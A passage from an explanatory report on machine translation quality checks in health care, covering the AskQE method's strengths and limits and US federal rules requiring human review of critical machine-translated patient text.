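| Until when? | until you speak with your kidney doctor | until you talk to your kidney doctor | 0.71 |

A doctor who reads the first row can see that the translation is dangerous. The overall score of 0.56 is less helpful because the second answer loses points for a harmless change of wording, and a correct translation that came back as "stop taking it" would also score 0.40 on the first question. Showing people the answers may therefore be more useful than giving them the score.

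Ki and colleagues first tested the method by having GPT-4o add errors to translations of Covid-19 information into five languages. Translations with misspellings, which they classed as minor errors, had an average score of 0.82, while those with changes of meaning, which they classed as critical, averaged 0.50.

Errors made by real translation systems lowered the score much less. On the bio-MQM data, the average score was 0.74 for segments with no error and 0.69 for those with a critical error. One wrong answer out of three or four may not change the average much, and harmless rewording lowers the score of good translations too.

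A simulated user also had to accept or reject each translation. The right decision was to reject any translation with a major or critical error. Decisions based on AskQE were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for xCOMET and 59.6% for MetricX.

AskQE's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because most translations in the data were acceptable. A simpler version of AskQE rejected a translation only when more than five answers differed. Segments averaged 3.4 questions, so that rule could reject very few translations, but it was right 74.2% of the time. A user who accepted nearly everything would have been almost as accurate as the full method while missing most of the serious errors. Accuracy doesn't show how many dangerous translations AskQE caught, and no doctors or patients took part.

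AskQE can still detect errors that a term count misses. In the kidney example, every medical term is correct and only the instruction has changed. AskQE could also detect a wrong dose or a missing step. In the Seattle study, one translation left out an instruction to take rescue medicine, so a question about what to take would have had no answer. A term count would detect that omission only if the glossary listed the medicine.

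Term counts detect errors that back-translation hides. *Wał rozrządu* and *wałek rozrządu* both come back as "camshaft", so back-translation would not show that a Polish manual mixes them. It would also miss the use of Germany's *Tarifvertrag* instead of *Kollektivvertrag* in a text for South Tyrol, since both mean "collective agreement".

Ki and colleagues found that AskQE is poor at detecting spelling mistakes and changes of degree, such as *small* becoming *very small*. A change of degree can matter in a list of warning signs. AskQE also can't catch mistakes in the source, so the "low back stain" would get a good score.

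### Rules on human review

In the United States, federal rules require human review of some machine translations in health care. The requirement applies if any of these is true:

- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The federal regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, published online in the eCFR, requires a qualified human translator to review the translation in these cases. It makes no exception for languages that machines translate well, so it covers GPT-4o's Spanish translations as well as its Armenian ones.

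The US Department of Health and Human Services based the requirement on its review of the research. It concluded that all the studies found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. That description still fits the Somali results from Seattle, but not the recent Spanish results.

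The department decided against requiring review of every machine translation, or requiring hospitals to tell patients when they use one. The exemption from review may be narrow in practice. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* argues that most health care documents are likely to meet at least one of the three conditions that trigger review. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation might be acceptable for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, in languages where it has proved reliable.

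The clause was in force on 20 July 2026. It belongs to the May 2024 rules under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, as eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) records. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a newer rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Under that rule, the department no longer treats a policy as discriminatory merely because it affects one group worse than another. The new rule rests on a different law and doesn't by itself remove the review requirement, but hospitals should check for amendments since July.

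Brewster and colleagues provide some evidence that review works. Their raters scored GPT-4o's translations both raw and after correction by professional linguists. The corrected versions were as good overall as translations that professionals wrote from scratch, and better in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish. They took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for those written from scratch.

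Armenian drafts needed so much work that correcting one took 11.2 minutes, compared with 13.0 for translating from scratch. Somali drafts were also poor, but correcting one took only 3.9 minutes, and the corrected versions scored below professional translations for accuracy and fluency. This may only reflect how particular editors worked, but it is also what one would expect if editors trusted the drafts too much. The federal rule specifies who must review a translation but not how thorough the review must be.
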